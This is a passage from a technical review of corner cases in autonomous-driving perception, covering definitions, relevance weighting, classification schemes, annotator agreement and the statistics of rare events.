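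Whether the trailer is a *semantic* corner case depends on the labels. The example has only two, and "obstacle" is a common one, so P_Y(ỹ) is not close to zero. If the rest of the street looks normal, the trailer isn't a covariate corner case either. It becomes a semantic one if the developers use a separate label for each type of vehicle. The person printed on the side of a van is a similar case, because pictures of people and the label "van" are both common in the training data but hardly ever occur together. The general formula therefore covers some inputs that fit neither type.

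The semantic type has another problem, because if the part of the image showing the trailer has zero probability, so does every complete image containing it. The complete image can have a positive density only if "density" refers to a rough summary of its overall appearance, which a single trailer barely changes.

### Why the density needs smoothing

The definition needs a summary of this kind anyway, because a training set of N different images, taken literally, gives each of them a probability of 1/N and every other image a probability of zero. A new photograph of an ordinary car would then be a corner case. To avoid this, developers have to spread the probability from the recorded images to similar ones, which requires deciding what counts as similar.

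Schmidt and colleagues measure similarity inside a segmentation network. The network's encoder turns an image into a grid of feature values, and they average each feature over the grid to get a short list of numbers, z. They then use one of two methods to estimate how close z is to the training data:

- They fit a mixture of bell-shaped curves to the training images' lists and read off its density at z.
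- They take the distance to the 50th-nearest training image, which gives the score s = −‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖².

If the score is below a chosen threshold, they classify the image as a covariate corner case. For semantic corner cases, they use an uncertainty score for each pixel, because averaging over the whole image would hide a single unfamiliar object. The uncertainty score is u = K / Σκₖ, where K is the number of classes and κₖ grows with the evidence for class k.

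The result depends on the network. If its features barely distinguish the trailer's flat grey side from a road surface, the trailer will appear to lie in a dense region. The result also depends on the scale of the features. Suppose all brightness values between 0 and 1 are equally common in the training data, so the density is the same everywhere. If an engineer squares the values, the density at an original brightness of 0.1 becomes ten times the density at 1, although the images have not changed.

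"Close to zero" is also a matter of degree. Schmidt and colleagues report that light fog is hard to detect with their method but does little harm to the model. Their explanation is that the density of such images isn't really close to zero. This is plausible, but it means someone still has to choose how low the density must be for an image to count as a corner case.

### Sensitivity to a small change

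*Corner case data description and detection* defines the set of corner cases as

{x : M(x + δ) ≠ y}, with 0 < |δ| ≤ ε,

where M is the model, y is the correct label of x, δ is a change to the input and ε is the largest change allowed. The formula leaves open whether one harmful change is enough. It has to be, because the paper wants the set to include correctly classified inputs close to the decision boundary.

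The pedestrian and the blur are near that boundary, so a small change can plausibly produce a wrong answer. The model is already wrong about the trailer and will stay wrong after most small changes. If the ordinary car is robust, the definition selects the other three images. The blur is included because the definition has no weight for relevance.

| Image | Weighted loss | Weighted loss with the true label | Weighted loss above 1 | Near-zero density | Sensitive to a small change |
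|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.10 | 0.10 | No | No | No |
| Green-shirted pedestrian | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distant blur | 0.10 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| Overturned trailer | 0.05 | 4.95 | Only with the label | Yes | Yes |

The assumption that the car is robust may well be wrong. Its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are 3.9, and the model's answer changes when they fall below 0. Suppose that changing one colour value by one grey level moves the log-odds by a millionth. Changing all 6.2 million colour values of a camera image by one grey level, each in the direction that lowers the log-odds, could then lower them by 6.2, more than the 3.9 needed to change the answer.

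If ε allows this, nearly every image may be a corner case. The definition is useful only if developers specify which changes count, for example only shifts in brightness or only a certain amount of blur.

The definition also requires the correct label. To search for corner cases, the paper compares the network's internal activations using a ratio called distance-based surprise adequacy:

DSA(x) = a / b.

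Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of its own class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. If a is 3 and b is 4, the ratio a/b is 0.75. A high ratio means the input is far from its own class compared with the gap between the classes. A variant in the paper measures b from the input itself, so a ratio near 1 means the input is about equally far from both classes.

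If an input has no label, the search has to use the class the model predicts. If the trailer's activations closely resemble those of clear lanes, its ratio is low and the search misses it. A density estimate on the same activations would probably miss it too.

Still, density and weighted loss seem worth using together. In the example, developers can use the weighted loss to find the pedestrian and the density to find the trailer. Neither measure needs a label once they have chosen the features and thresholds. Weighting by relevance would then remove unfamiliar objects that don't matter.

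### Who sets the weights

Schmidt and colleagues object that relevance weights are ambiguous and that the resulting corner cases depend on a particular model. The first objection has some force. If the pedestrian's weight were 2.4 instead of 5, the score would be 0.96 and the example would contain no corner cases. Doubling both the weights and the threshold doesn't change which cases qualify, so only the ratio between them matters, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose it.

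The outcome also depends on whether mistakes have different weights. Suppose that missing an obstacle has a weight of 5 and braking for nothing has a weight of 1. For the pedestrian, "clear lane" has an expected loss of 5 × 0.6 = 3, and "obstacle" has an expected loss of only 0.4, so the score falls to 0.4. With these weights, no value of p can give a score above 5/6, so a threshold of 1 would rule out every input.

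But leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the choice. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that a model that always gives the most probable answer treats all mistakes as equally bad. In their example, a model gives "street" a probability of 60 percent and "dog" 40 percent. If mistaking a dog for the street is twice as bad as the reverse, answering "street" has an expected loss of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and answering "dog" 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the model should answer "dog".

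Chan and colleagues asked the public to set these costs in an online survey. The 520 respondents gave 5,045 ratings of how serious various mistakes would be, on a scale from 1 to a million. Each answered in a randomly assigned role, either as a passenger of the self-driving car or as someone outside it. Those in the outside role rated mistaking a person for drivable ground about six times as serious as passengers did. But the difference between the two groups was much smaller than the difference between the average rating and equal costs for all mistakes.

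The researchers then used the average costs in a segmentation network. The network found 94.3 percent of the pixels showing people, up from 91.8 percent with equal costs. But the share of pixels it labeled "person" that were correct fell from 88.2 to 85.5 percent, and its overall segmentation score fell from 90.0 to 81.6 percent. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the survey's costs in real cars.

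The objection about dependence on a model is weaker. The density method also depends on a model, because it needs an encoder to compare images. And developers need to know where their own car's model will fail. Schmidt and colleagues describe fog that doesn't affect a model's performance as less critical, which is a judgement of relevance. Weights at least make such judgements explicit, so that other people can challenge them. The weights are more convincing if developers can derive them from something measurable.

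### Estimating relevance from images

The yes-or-no relevance in the definition by Bolte and colleagues is the simplest kind of weight. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, developed a graded weight for each pixel. They built it into intersection over union (IoU), a standard score for segmentation:

IoU_w = TP / (TP + Σ w(i) · e(i)).

TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to a class, and e(i) is 1 if pixel i is an error for that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model labels 60 pixels of a pedestrian correctly and misses 40. The ordinary score is 60/100 = 0.60. If each missed pixel has a weight of 2, the score falls to 60/140 ≈ 0.43.

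The weight w(i) is an average of five criteria, each with its own multiplier:

- how many people and riders are nearby in the image;
- how low the model's confidence is;
- how unusual the location is for the predicted class;
- how soon the car would reach the spot at 50 km/h;
- how much the injuries from such a mistake would typically cost.

In one test, Breitenstein and colleagues relabelled part of a person as road. The image's ordinary score was 60.67 percent, close to the dataset's per-image average of 61.47 percent, so the score did not stand out. The weighted score was lower, at 56.03 percent.

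The paper also compares types of corner case. Weighting lowered the score by 5.1 percentage points for images with an unusual setting or weather, and by 2.3 points for familiar objects in unusual numbers. It raised the score slightly for unknown objects and for physical effects such as overexposure. The paper concludes that the first two types are especially relevant for its model, but it used only three images of each type, far too few for a reliable ranking.

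The confidence criterion is questionable because it gives an error less weight when the model is confident. If a model confidently labels a trailer as road, for example, the mistake counts for less. Breitenstein and colleagues also note that there is no generally accepted table of how serious different mistakes are.

### Estimating relevance from the effect on driving

Later work has mostly tried to measure what a mistake would mean for the car's movement. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake for an object that its detector missed. If neither vehicle is accelerating beforehand, the required deceleration is

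a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For a robotaxi doing 50 km/h towards a stationary trailer, this gives 0.7 m/s² at 150 metres, 2.7 at 40 metres and 6.1 at 20 metres. On their scale, anything below 2 is safe and anything above 6 is an imminent danger. These units make the weights much easier to discuss than a bare number such as 5.

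For a phantom object, which the detector reports but which doesn't exist, they multiply the average deceleration by how long the error lasts. One phantom object persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total. They also calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object, and report it separately because combining the numbers could hide some dangerous cases. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead merges quality, relevance and detection time into one score, which makes systems easier to compare.

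On two public driving datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for serious errors. But the number of serious errors depends heavily on how one determines which objects the car might hit. On one of the datasets, a broad test of whether the car and another vehicle could collide left 2,946 serious misses. A stricter test, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, left 47. The broad test includes many irrelevant objects, since roughly 90 percent of the missed cars rated as serious were not in the car's path. The strict test can miss collisions that would result from a later manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues recommend their method for finding candidates to examine, but not for certifying that a car is safe.

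*SToRe3D* (2026) instead compares the areas that the car and each other road user will sweep through over the next five seconds. With a distance setting of 1.2 metres, it classifies about 10 percent of road users as relevant, or roughly three per frame.

Another approach measures how much an object changes the car's plan. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) runs the planning software twice, first on an empty simulated road and then with one object added. The object's relevance is the average distance between the car's planned positions in the two runs. A vehicle that forced the car to slow down at a junction scored 6.1 metres, while one that stopped to give way scored 0. However, an earlier dataset with human labels treats vehicles that stop to give way as important.

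They add objects because removing them can give misleading results. If a car is waiting to turn left and two vehicles are approaching, removing either one makes no difference because the car still has to wait for the other, so both would appear irrelevant. They also trained a small model to predict relevance on 10,000 simulated scenes at one junction. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per object and explains 79 percent of the variation, but it can't be expected to work at other junctions without more training.

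Two of the same authors went back to removing objects in a later study. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, define the relevance of an object as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δd / 1.5 m),

where Δv is the change in planned speed and Δd is the average shift in the planned path when the object disappears. The two constants are the changes that can occur just from listing the same objects in a different order, so an object is relevant only if R is greater than 1. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but the problem of the two approaching vehicles remains.

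They used this measure to test a popular shortcut: reading relevance from a model's attention weights, which control how much information flows from each object to the output. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, the shortcut worked well on simple roads with one relevant object. On straight roads with several lanes and two relevant objects, it found only 48.6 percent of the relevant objects, even at its most sensitive setting.

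Measuring the effect on the plan removes much of the ambiguity that Schmidt and colleagues criticise, but it assumes that the planner reacts sensibly. If the planner has the trailer's exact position and still drives towards it at full speed, the plan is the same as it would be without the trailer, so the trailer's measured relevance is zero. Lusvarghi and colleagues call their measure more accurate than human labels. This is true for identifying what influences the car, but developers still need human judgement or a physical calculation, such as the required braking, to determine what *should* influence it.

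## Classification schemes: place of origin and properties

Researchers also sort corner cases by where they arise and what properties they have, because developers can't work out what to repair from measures of relevance, which rank corner cases by importance. For example, a broken camera and an unfamiliar trailer can be equally dangerous for a robotaxi, but a developer would fix the first problem by replacing a part and the second by adding new training data.

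### Five levels for camera images

Jasmin Breitenstein and three colleagues proposed an influential scheme in 2020 and added examples in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*. It covers camera images only and has five levels:

- At the pixel level, some or all of the pixels have the wrong values. A few dead pixels are a "local outlier", and an image overexposed by the setting sun is a "global outlier".
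- At the domain level, the surroundings as a whole change, for example after heavy snow, or when a car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel and everyone is driving on the left.
- At the object level, something unknown appears, such as a bear or a walking frame.
- At the scene level, known objects appear in unusual numbers, as in a demonstration, or in an unusual place, like a tree lying on the street.
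- At the scenario level, the course of events is what matters, so a detector needs a sequence of images to recognise it.

The levels run from the corner cases that should be easiest to detect to those that should be hardest. Overexposure can be detected from the image alone, but detecting that a driver has ignored a stop sign requires some knowledge of normal behaviour. The order is theoretical, and individual cases may not follow it. The scheme includes 28 example situations, written so that a team could film them.

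Scenarios fall into three groups, depending on whether the training data contained something similar and whether a collision is likely. "Risky" scenarios are known but dangerous, such as overtaking a cyclist. "Novel" scenarios are unknown but not especially dangerous, such as joining a motorway when the training data contained no motorway entrances. "Anomalous" scenarios are both unknown and dangerous, such as a person suddenly stepping out from behind a parked trailer. Known, harmless scenarios are ordinary driving.

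These groups don't fit well with the definition that the scheme adopts from Bolte and colleagues, which requires an unpredictable object. For example, a car that has overtaken a thousand cyclists can predict the next one fairly well. Some of the categories are also hard to separate. The scheme lists the shadow of a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a wall as an object-level example, but a second later the same pedestrian could be an anomalous scenario.

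### Layers for other sensors and for the model

A car that also uses radar and lidar can fail in ways that no camera image shows. In 2021 Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to these sensors and grouped the levels into three layers. The sensor layer has a hardware level for damaged parts and a physical level for influences such as glare. The content layer holds the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer holds the scenario level.

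They also introduced a method layer for corner cases that come from the machine learning method or from the distribution of the data. People can usually recognise a case in the other layers by looking at the recording, but a case in the method layer may look ordinary to them, as an adversarial example does, because it is difficult only for the model.

Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) started from the sensors instead. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, they carried out a hazard and operability study, in which engineers examine each part of a system and ask how it could deviate from its intended function. They produced a structured list of things that can degrade lidar data and connected it to an existing list for cameras.

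Cameras and lidar share many risk factors because they work in similar ways, which is a good reason not to file every failure under a single sensor. Both may miss a glass wall, for example, and then the car can't use one to correct the other.

### Thirty-one categories for movements

In *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022), Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues developed a separate scheme for unusual trajectories. They count a trajectory, the path a road user takes over time, as a corner case if it is highly relevant and, in most cases, rare and anomalous. If a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes while the nearest car is far away, her path is relevant for training a model to predict pedestrians' movements, but it hardly matters for safe driving until a car comes close.

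Each corner case gets a row and a column in a table. The column records which data a detector would need:

- the trajectory of the road user who caused the case;
- that trajectory and those of other road users;
- that trajectory and information about the surroundings, such as lanes and traffic rules;
- all of these.

A detector can identify a burst tyre from the car's own movement, but to identify a car running a red light it also needs the state of the traffic light, because a car crossing on green can follow exactly the same path.

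The row shows where the case originated. Rösch and colleagues describe a chain that applies to both people and automated cars: perception, decision making, goals and risk tolerance, execution, and the body or vehicle. They add limited attention or computing power, gaps in knowledge, the environment, recording errors, and mistakes in the map or other static information. Seven of these ten origins have one category for each of the four kinds of data, and the other three have one category each, for a total of 31.

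Recording errors need a category because they can create a corner case that exists only in the data. If a tracking program loses a cyclist and detects her again two metres to the left, the dataset contains a sudden swerve, even though she rode in a straight line.

The scheme's weakness is that an event can have several origins. Rösch and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes another car's right of way because the low winter sun has blinded him. The origin could be the environment, but it could also be perception, if a more observant driver would have seen the other car, or risk tolerance, if a more careful one would have approached the junction more slowly. They conclude that the choice depends on the application or the user's judgement, and that assigning several categories can be better.

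The same problem appears when Rösch and colleagues apply their own scheme. In a simulated accident, a bus blocks a driver's view and the driver hits a cyclist. They assign this accident to decision making, because the driver should have allowed for hidden road users. But their table also lists failing to give way because of an obstructed view, with the environment as its origin.

They also found several U-turns in 13 hours of recordings from a junction in Braunschweig where a sign forbids them, and assigned these to gaps in knowledge. A camera at the junction can't show whether a driver didn't know the rule, overlooked the sign or ignored it. The paper warns that it is often impossible to identify a knowledge error from a trajectory, and recommends assigning such errors to the stage where they become visible.

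### Causes on the network's side

The early schemes describe the scene in some detail but do not subdivide the method layer. In *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving*, Zhou and Beyerer (2023) classified the causes of corner cases from the perspective of neural network interpretability. They related the network's performance and robustness to the data points available during development and validation, and demonstrated their taxonomy on camera images and lidar data.

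Considering the available data is useful because similar failures can need different fixes. If a detector misses a cyclist, collecting more examples is the obvious first step when the training set contains no similar cyclists, but it is unlikely to be the best remedy when the set already contains thousands.

The 2024 review that combined the verbal definitions also divided the method layer into three levels, based on the steps of developing a model:

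- The input level covers problems with the data, such as wrong labels, noise or too few examples of a class.
- The model level covers problems that come from the model's design or its lack of knowledge.
- The deployment level covers mismatches between the conditions a model was built for and those in which it runs.

The review places adversarial examples at the input level because someone has altered the data. This is debatable, since the same alteration may have no effect on another model. Heidecker and colleagues had discussed them in 2021 as part of the method layer, which avoids having to choose between the data and the model as their place of origin.

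### From nine levels to two types

The combined scheme has nine levels. Schmidt and colleagues consider this kind of example-based classification subjective and reduce the levels to their two types, semantic (something unfamiliar in a familiar scene) and covariate (a scene that looks unfamiliar as a whole). The table gives an example of each level and the type they assign to it.

| Layer | Level | Example | Type |
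|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | The camera has fallen down and some of its pixels are dead | Covariate |
| Sensor | Physical | The setting sun overexposes the image | Covariate |
| Content | Domain | A car trained on city streets drives in the countryside | Covariate |
| Content | Object | A bear stands in a residential street | Semantic |
| Content | Scene | A fallen tree lies on the road | Unclear |
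| Temporal | Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Only partly covered |
| Method | Input | Someone has labelled cyclists as pedestrians in the training data | None given |
| Method | Model | The network shrinks its input so much that distant pedestrians disappear | None given |
| Method | Deployment | The car doesn't deliver the radar data that the model needs | None given |

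Risky scenarios are the clearest exception to Schmidt and colleagues' claim that their two types can describe all the earlier examples. Overtaking a cyclist, for instance, is familiar, so neither the image nor the labels have a probability close to zero. In their comparison of the schemes, they tick neither type for risky scenarios and note only that the car has to adapt its behaviour.

The person behind the trailer is harder to classify. Before she steps out, the image contains nothing unfamiliar, and afterwards it may show an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary road. Schmidt and colleagues call this an "observability" case, because the car has to infer what it can't see from earlier images or prior knowledge. They leave such cases to future work, so in effect they have three types but define only two.

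The scene level is also a problem because the paper's text assigns it to the semantic type, while its table has a tick for the covariate type and a bracketed tick for the semantic type. According to the text, a fallen tree can act like an unknown object if the model depends on where objects normally appear. If the model recognises trees anywhere, the fallen tree isn't a corner case. This seems reasonable, but it means that nobody can classify the scene without knowing the model.

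Local outliers don't fit well either, because covariate cases are supposed to affect the whole image, but a few dead pixels leave nearly all of it unchanged. When Schmidt and colleagues added white boxes to images, their detector didn't reliably flag boxes that covered less than 0.7 percent of the image.

Still, the reduction is useful for choosing a detector, because a method that compares whole images can easily overlook a single strange object. It is less useful for deciding how to fix a failure, because dead pixels and a drive in the countryside are both covariate cases, but new training data makes sense only for the drive.

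### One case at several levels

The nine levels overlap, and fog can belong to four of them. It scatters the lidar's laser light (physical level) and changes the appearance of the whole street (domain level). A failure in fog also belongs to the model level if the model has learned too little about fog, and to the deployment level if the company approved the car for foggy roads without any recordings made in fog.

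According to the 2024 review, the domain and deployment levels can have the same effect but differ in origin. Domain-level cases arise because the world has changed, while deployment-level cases arise because the training data never covered enough of it. For example, an unusually early snowfall belongs to the domain level. If a company records training data only in summer and then starts a service in Oslo in January, the snow belongs to the deployment level, because it was predictable and the company failed to plan for it. The model receives the same kind of image in both cases, so a developer can't determine the level from the failure alone.

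The levels overlap because they describe different things. Some describe what is unusual on the road, some the part of the car that recorded it badly, and some the step of development that went wrong. A team could avoid most of the conflict by recording all three for each failure instead of choosing one level. Rösch and colleagues do something similar by separating the required data from the origin.

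The levels work better as a checklist, where it doesn't matter much if a scenario fits two levels, as long as no level is empty. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses them to choose ten scenarios that together cover every category. In one of them, a car suddenly drives into dense fog. A person describes each scenario, software turns the description into a formal one, and a simulator runs it. Bogdoll and colleagues had argued for such formal descriptions a year earlier, using three challenging situations from real traffic.

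Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, divided the scenario level much more finely, sorting 1,709 dashcam clips into 88 categories, 46 with collisions and 42 without. Whether a collision occurred is easier to judge than whether one was likely, because an impact is usually visible in the video, while its likelihood is a matter of opinion. However, this division groups near misses with unusual but safe events.

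None of these levels determines what a car should do. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExceptionDrive* that a car may need to stop for a vehicle that blocks the lane, yield to the same vehicle if it occupies a junction, or drive around it if there is room. Hazards that look very different can also require the same response. *ExceptionDrive* therefore groups its test cases into six families based on the planning problem, such as blocked lanes and conflicts at intersections.

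### Sixteen properties

A property describes a corner case without assigning it to a single place. The 2024 review lists sixteen and considers most of them from the viewpoint of both a person and a model. Six describe the data:

- Novelty is how unfamiliar an input is. For a person it depends on experience, so something ancient can be new. For a model it depends on the training data. The two can disagree, as they do about an adversarial example.
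- Ambiguity means that an input doesn't clearly belong to one class. A person can understand a three-wheeled motorcycle from its parts. A model that knows only cars and motorcycles has no correct class for it.
- Natural or artificial describes whether a case arose by itself or someone generated or manipulated it. People care about the difference and can often see it, but most models process both in the same way.
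- Quality is the condition of the recording and its labels. Motion blur and wrong labels both reduce it.
- Complexity is the number of factors that interact in the data.
- Rarity is how seldom something occurs, and also how hard it is to record.

Seven describe the model's behaviour:

- Traceability is whether a person can connect the failure to something in the input.
- Explainability is whether a developer can say how the failure came about.
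- Difficulty is how hard it is for the model to learn or handle the case.
- Predictability is how well the previous moments indicate what comes next. A pedestrian who looks left and right before crossing is easy to predict. A sudden hardware failure is mostly impossible to predict, for people as well as models.
- Uncertainty covers both the model's lack of knowledge and the randomness in the data, which researchers measure in several ways.
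- Reliability is how consistently the model gives correct answers as the input varies. For users, the effect of low reliability is a loss of trust.
- Inconsistency means that similar inputs lead to conflicting answers. A model may detect a car in one video frame and miss it in the next, or a camera may show a pedestrian who is absent from the lidar data.

The last three concern the application:

- Relevance is how much a correct answer matters for the task.
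- Coverage is how much of what the system will encounter the developers considered in training and testing. People think of it as a list of situations, usually the operational design domain. For a model it is the part of the space of possible inputs that the data fill.
- Misspecification is a mismatch between what a model was built for and what it has to do, for example when an unplanned class of vehicle appears.

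The division into groups isn't very strict. The review describes data properties as assignable to a single sample, but it defines novelty relative to a given model. Developers who maintain a shared library of cases could record an image's quality once, but they would have to reassess its novelty for every model.

### Rarity and novelty

Rarity is a fact about the world or a dataset, whereas novelty depends on who or what receives the input. A fire engine with flashing lights is rare on most streets, but it isn't novel to a model trained on thousands of pictures of them. Trams are common in Zurich, but they are novel to a model trained only on data from a city without trams. Retraining that model on enough pictures of trams removes the novelty without changing how common trams are in Zurich.

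The trams are the more urgent problem because a car in Zurich would meet them many times a day. This problem is also easy to fix, since a few days of driving would provide plenty of examples. For the fire engines, the model mainly needs regular tests to make sure that an update hasn't made it worse. The hardest cases are both rare and novel, such as an overturned trailer of an unknown type, because ordinary driving will provide almost no examples of them.

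Rarity and novelty are easy to confuse because "rare" can also mean rare in the training data. The review uses "rare" as a grade of novelty, between "common" and "unknown". But an input with few training examples isn't necessarily novel in every sense. A model that has seen one fire engine and a million lorries may handle the next fire engine well, because fire engines look like lorries.

The distinction also helps with the dispute about whether a corner case has to be rare. The fire engine could qualify only under BSI's definition, and only if it were part of an unusual combination. The tram could qualify only under definitions based on gaps in the training data. A developer who records the two properties separately can apply either kind of definition without examining the cases again.

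### Traceability and explainability

The review's example of a traceable failure is a pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge. Anyone who sees the picture can suggest that the model confused the shirt with the hedge, but that doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. It may have relied on colour, on the texture of the fabric or on the missing outline, and each possibility would require different training data.

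A failure caused by an adversarial example can be at least partly explainable even when it isn't traceable by eye. A person who compares the original and altered pictures may see no difference, but the person who made the alteration can often calculate how each small change pushed the model's output towards the wrong answer.

Traceability is easy to overestimate because people readily find a plausible cause in a picture but cannot confirm it from the picture alone. The reflective strips in the night-time braking tests, for example, are a plausible but unconfirmed cause. A "traceable" label should therefore count as a hypothesis until someone has changed the suspected feature and rerun the model.

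### Complexity and difficulty

Complexity is a property of the data, while difficulty depends on both the data and the model processing it. A junction at noon with thirty cars, cyclists and pedestrians is complex, but it may be easy for a model trained on many such junctions if everyone is clearly visible.

The dark road in the braking tests was the opposite. The scene was simple, with little besides one mannequin, but it was too difficult for two of the three cars.

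According to the review, complex situations should contain more corner cases because more influences come together in them. This is plausible, but it can mislead a team that selects test scenes by the number of objects in them. The team would test busy junctions many times and might never test an empty road.

Difficulty can also come from the training process. If one class has a hundred times as many examples as another, a model may struggle with the smaller class even when its members are easy to recognise. A more balanced training set could reduce this difficulty.

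### What the properties are useful for

The 2024 review proposes using the properties to describe, explain and reproduce corner cases and to generate new ones. Reproducing a case means making the same failure happen again, while generating means producing new, similar cases. The review gives little detail on which property helps with which task. In the table, "yes" marks a use that the review states, "inferred" marks one that only follows from the definitions, and a dash means the property contributes little.

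| Property | Description | Explanation | Reproduction | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Inferred | – | Inferred |
| Ambiguity | Yes | Inferred | – | Inferred |
| Natural or artificial | Yes | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Quality | Yes | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Complexity | Yes | – | Inferred | Inferred |
| Rarity | Yes | – | – | Inferred |
| Traceability | Yes | Inferred | Yes | Yes |
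| Explainability | Yes | Yes | Inferred | Inferred |
| Difficulty | Yes | – | – | – |
| Predictability | Yes | – | – | Inferred |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Inferred | – | Inferred |
| Reliability | Yes | – | Inferred | – |
| Inconsistency | Yes | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Relevance | Yes | – | – | Inferred |
| Coverage | Yes | Inferred | – | Inferred |
| Misspecification | Yes | Inferred | – | Inferred |

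Quality is useful for generation because a program can add blur or noise to any image. Rarity indicates when an image is worth generating, though it doesn't help produce one. Reliability matters for reproduction because a failure that occurs in one of twenty slightly different images may not appear on the first attempt. Complexity also matters for reproduction because every factor that contributed to a failure may have to be present again.

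Difficulty is the least useful of the sixteen properties. Saying that a model failed because the case was difficult adds almost nothing to saying that it failed. The review notes that poor quality or ambiguity can make an input difficult, and these are much better clues to why the model failed.

Several other properties overlap. The review's example of uncertainty is a frightened pedestrian who might stop, crouch or jump into the road, and its example of low predictability is a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the street. Each example would fit both properties. A misspecified model will also usually lack coverage, since nobody tests for conditions that the plan left out. Overlap matters less between properties than between levels, because a case can have several properties at once. But a developer who adds up the properties to decide which case is worst would count some causes twice.

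### Whether people agree on the categories

If two engineers put the same failure into different categories, statistics about those categories mean little. No one seems to have published measurements of how often people agree when they apply the levels, the 31 trajectory categories or the 16 properties.

Such a measurement has to allow for agreement by chance. The collection that supplied most of the clips used by Manalu and colleagues contains 9,142 clips of collisions and 626 others, so 93.6 percent show collisions. Two people who labelled clips at random in these proportions would agree 88 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

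κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Two people who agree on 94 percent of these clips would have a kappa of only (0.94 − 0.88) / 0.12 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Manalu and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.96, but this measures how well people agreed with an automatic judge on whether a model's description of a clip was correct, not how well people agree with each other when classifying corner cases. They also kept only clips in which the corner case was unambiguous, which is sensible for testing models. A study of agreement would have to include ambiguous clips, because people are likely to classify those differently.

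The closest measurement comes from another field, in *ATBench* (2026), a test collection for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety each classified 50 unsafe runs. They matched the collection's final labels in 84.7 percent of cases for the source of the risk, 84.7 percent for the kind of harm, and only 67.3 percent for the way the agent failed.

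These figures aren't corrected for chance, and 50 runs is a small sample. An annotator who matched 60 percent of the labels could have a true rate between about 46 and 74 percent. Agents also fail differently from cars. Still, the pattern suggests people may find it easier to agree on where a danger came from and what it led to than on what went wrong in between. If this is also true for driving, the sensor and content layers should be fairly reliable and the method layer much less so.

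Work on labelling for driving gives further reason to expect disagreement. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that ambiguous or incomplete guidelines make annotators' labels vary more. One practitioner had used a set of categories that "didn't include trams" because it came from the US. An annotator using such a scheme has to put a tram in another category, and two annotators may well choose different ones.

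Developers can also test agreement while building a scheme. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) does this for failures of AI agents. Four language models label the same runs using a draft set of categories, with a target average kappa of at least 0.75. If they miss the target, the procedure merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. The models discuss some of their labels and may overlook the same things, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee that people would agree.

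The same approach could work for corner cases, with engineers in place of language models. The domain and deployment levels would be an obvious first pair to test, since the same image can belong to either. If engineers can't tell the two levels apart even with access to the training records, merging them would lose little. Engineers might agree more often if they answered separate questions about the road, the sensor and the development process, because each question would have fewer defensible answers.

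## Statistical evidence: how rare corner cases are

Even if engineers agreed on how to classify known corner cases, they would still need to know how much danger remains in the ones they haven't found. They can't list these, but they can estimate how often such cases will occur.

### The chance of missing a case

Suppose a situation occurs on average once in m miles, and each occurrence is independent of the others. A test fleet that drives n miles should meet it n/m times on average, and the probability that the fleet never meets it is

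exp(−n/m).

If a situation occurs once per million miles, a million-mile test has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a three-million-mile test has a 5 percent chance. If it occurs once per 100 million miles, a million-mile test has a 99 percent chance of missing it.

Koopman compares this to studying the Powerball lottery from a sample of tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a sample of a million tickets has a 99.7 percent chance of containing no grand-prize winner. Someone who had only such a sample would have no reason to think the prize exists.

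The formula also gives the rule of three. If something has not happened in n miles, its true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. For example, a fleet that has driven 30 million miles without hitting an animal probably hits animals less than once per 10 million miles.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) applies similar reasoning to a whole car. To show that a car has no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he suggests a billion miles of testing with fewer than ten mishaps. That distance is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The test is still lenient, because a car that averages exactly one mishap per 100 million miles would pass 46 percent of the time. For 95 percent confidence, the car could have no more than four mishaps.

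In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that proving a car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover that distance.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The rule of three deals with one kind of event that somebody has already thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, covers all unseen kinds together. It gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as

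f₁/n,

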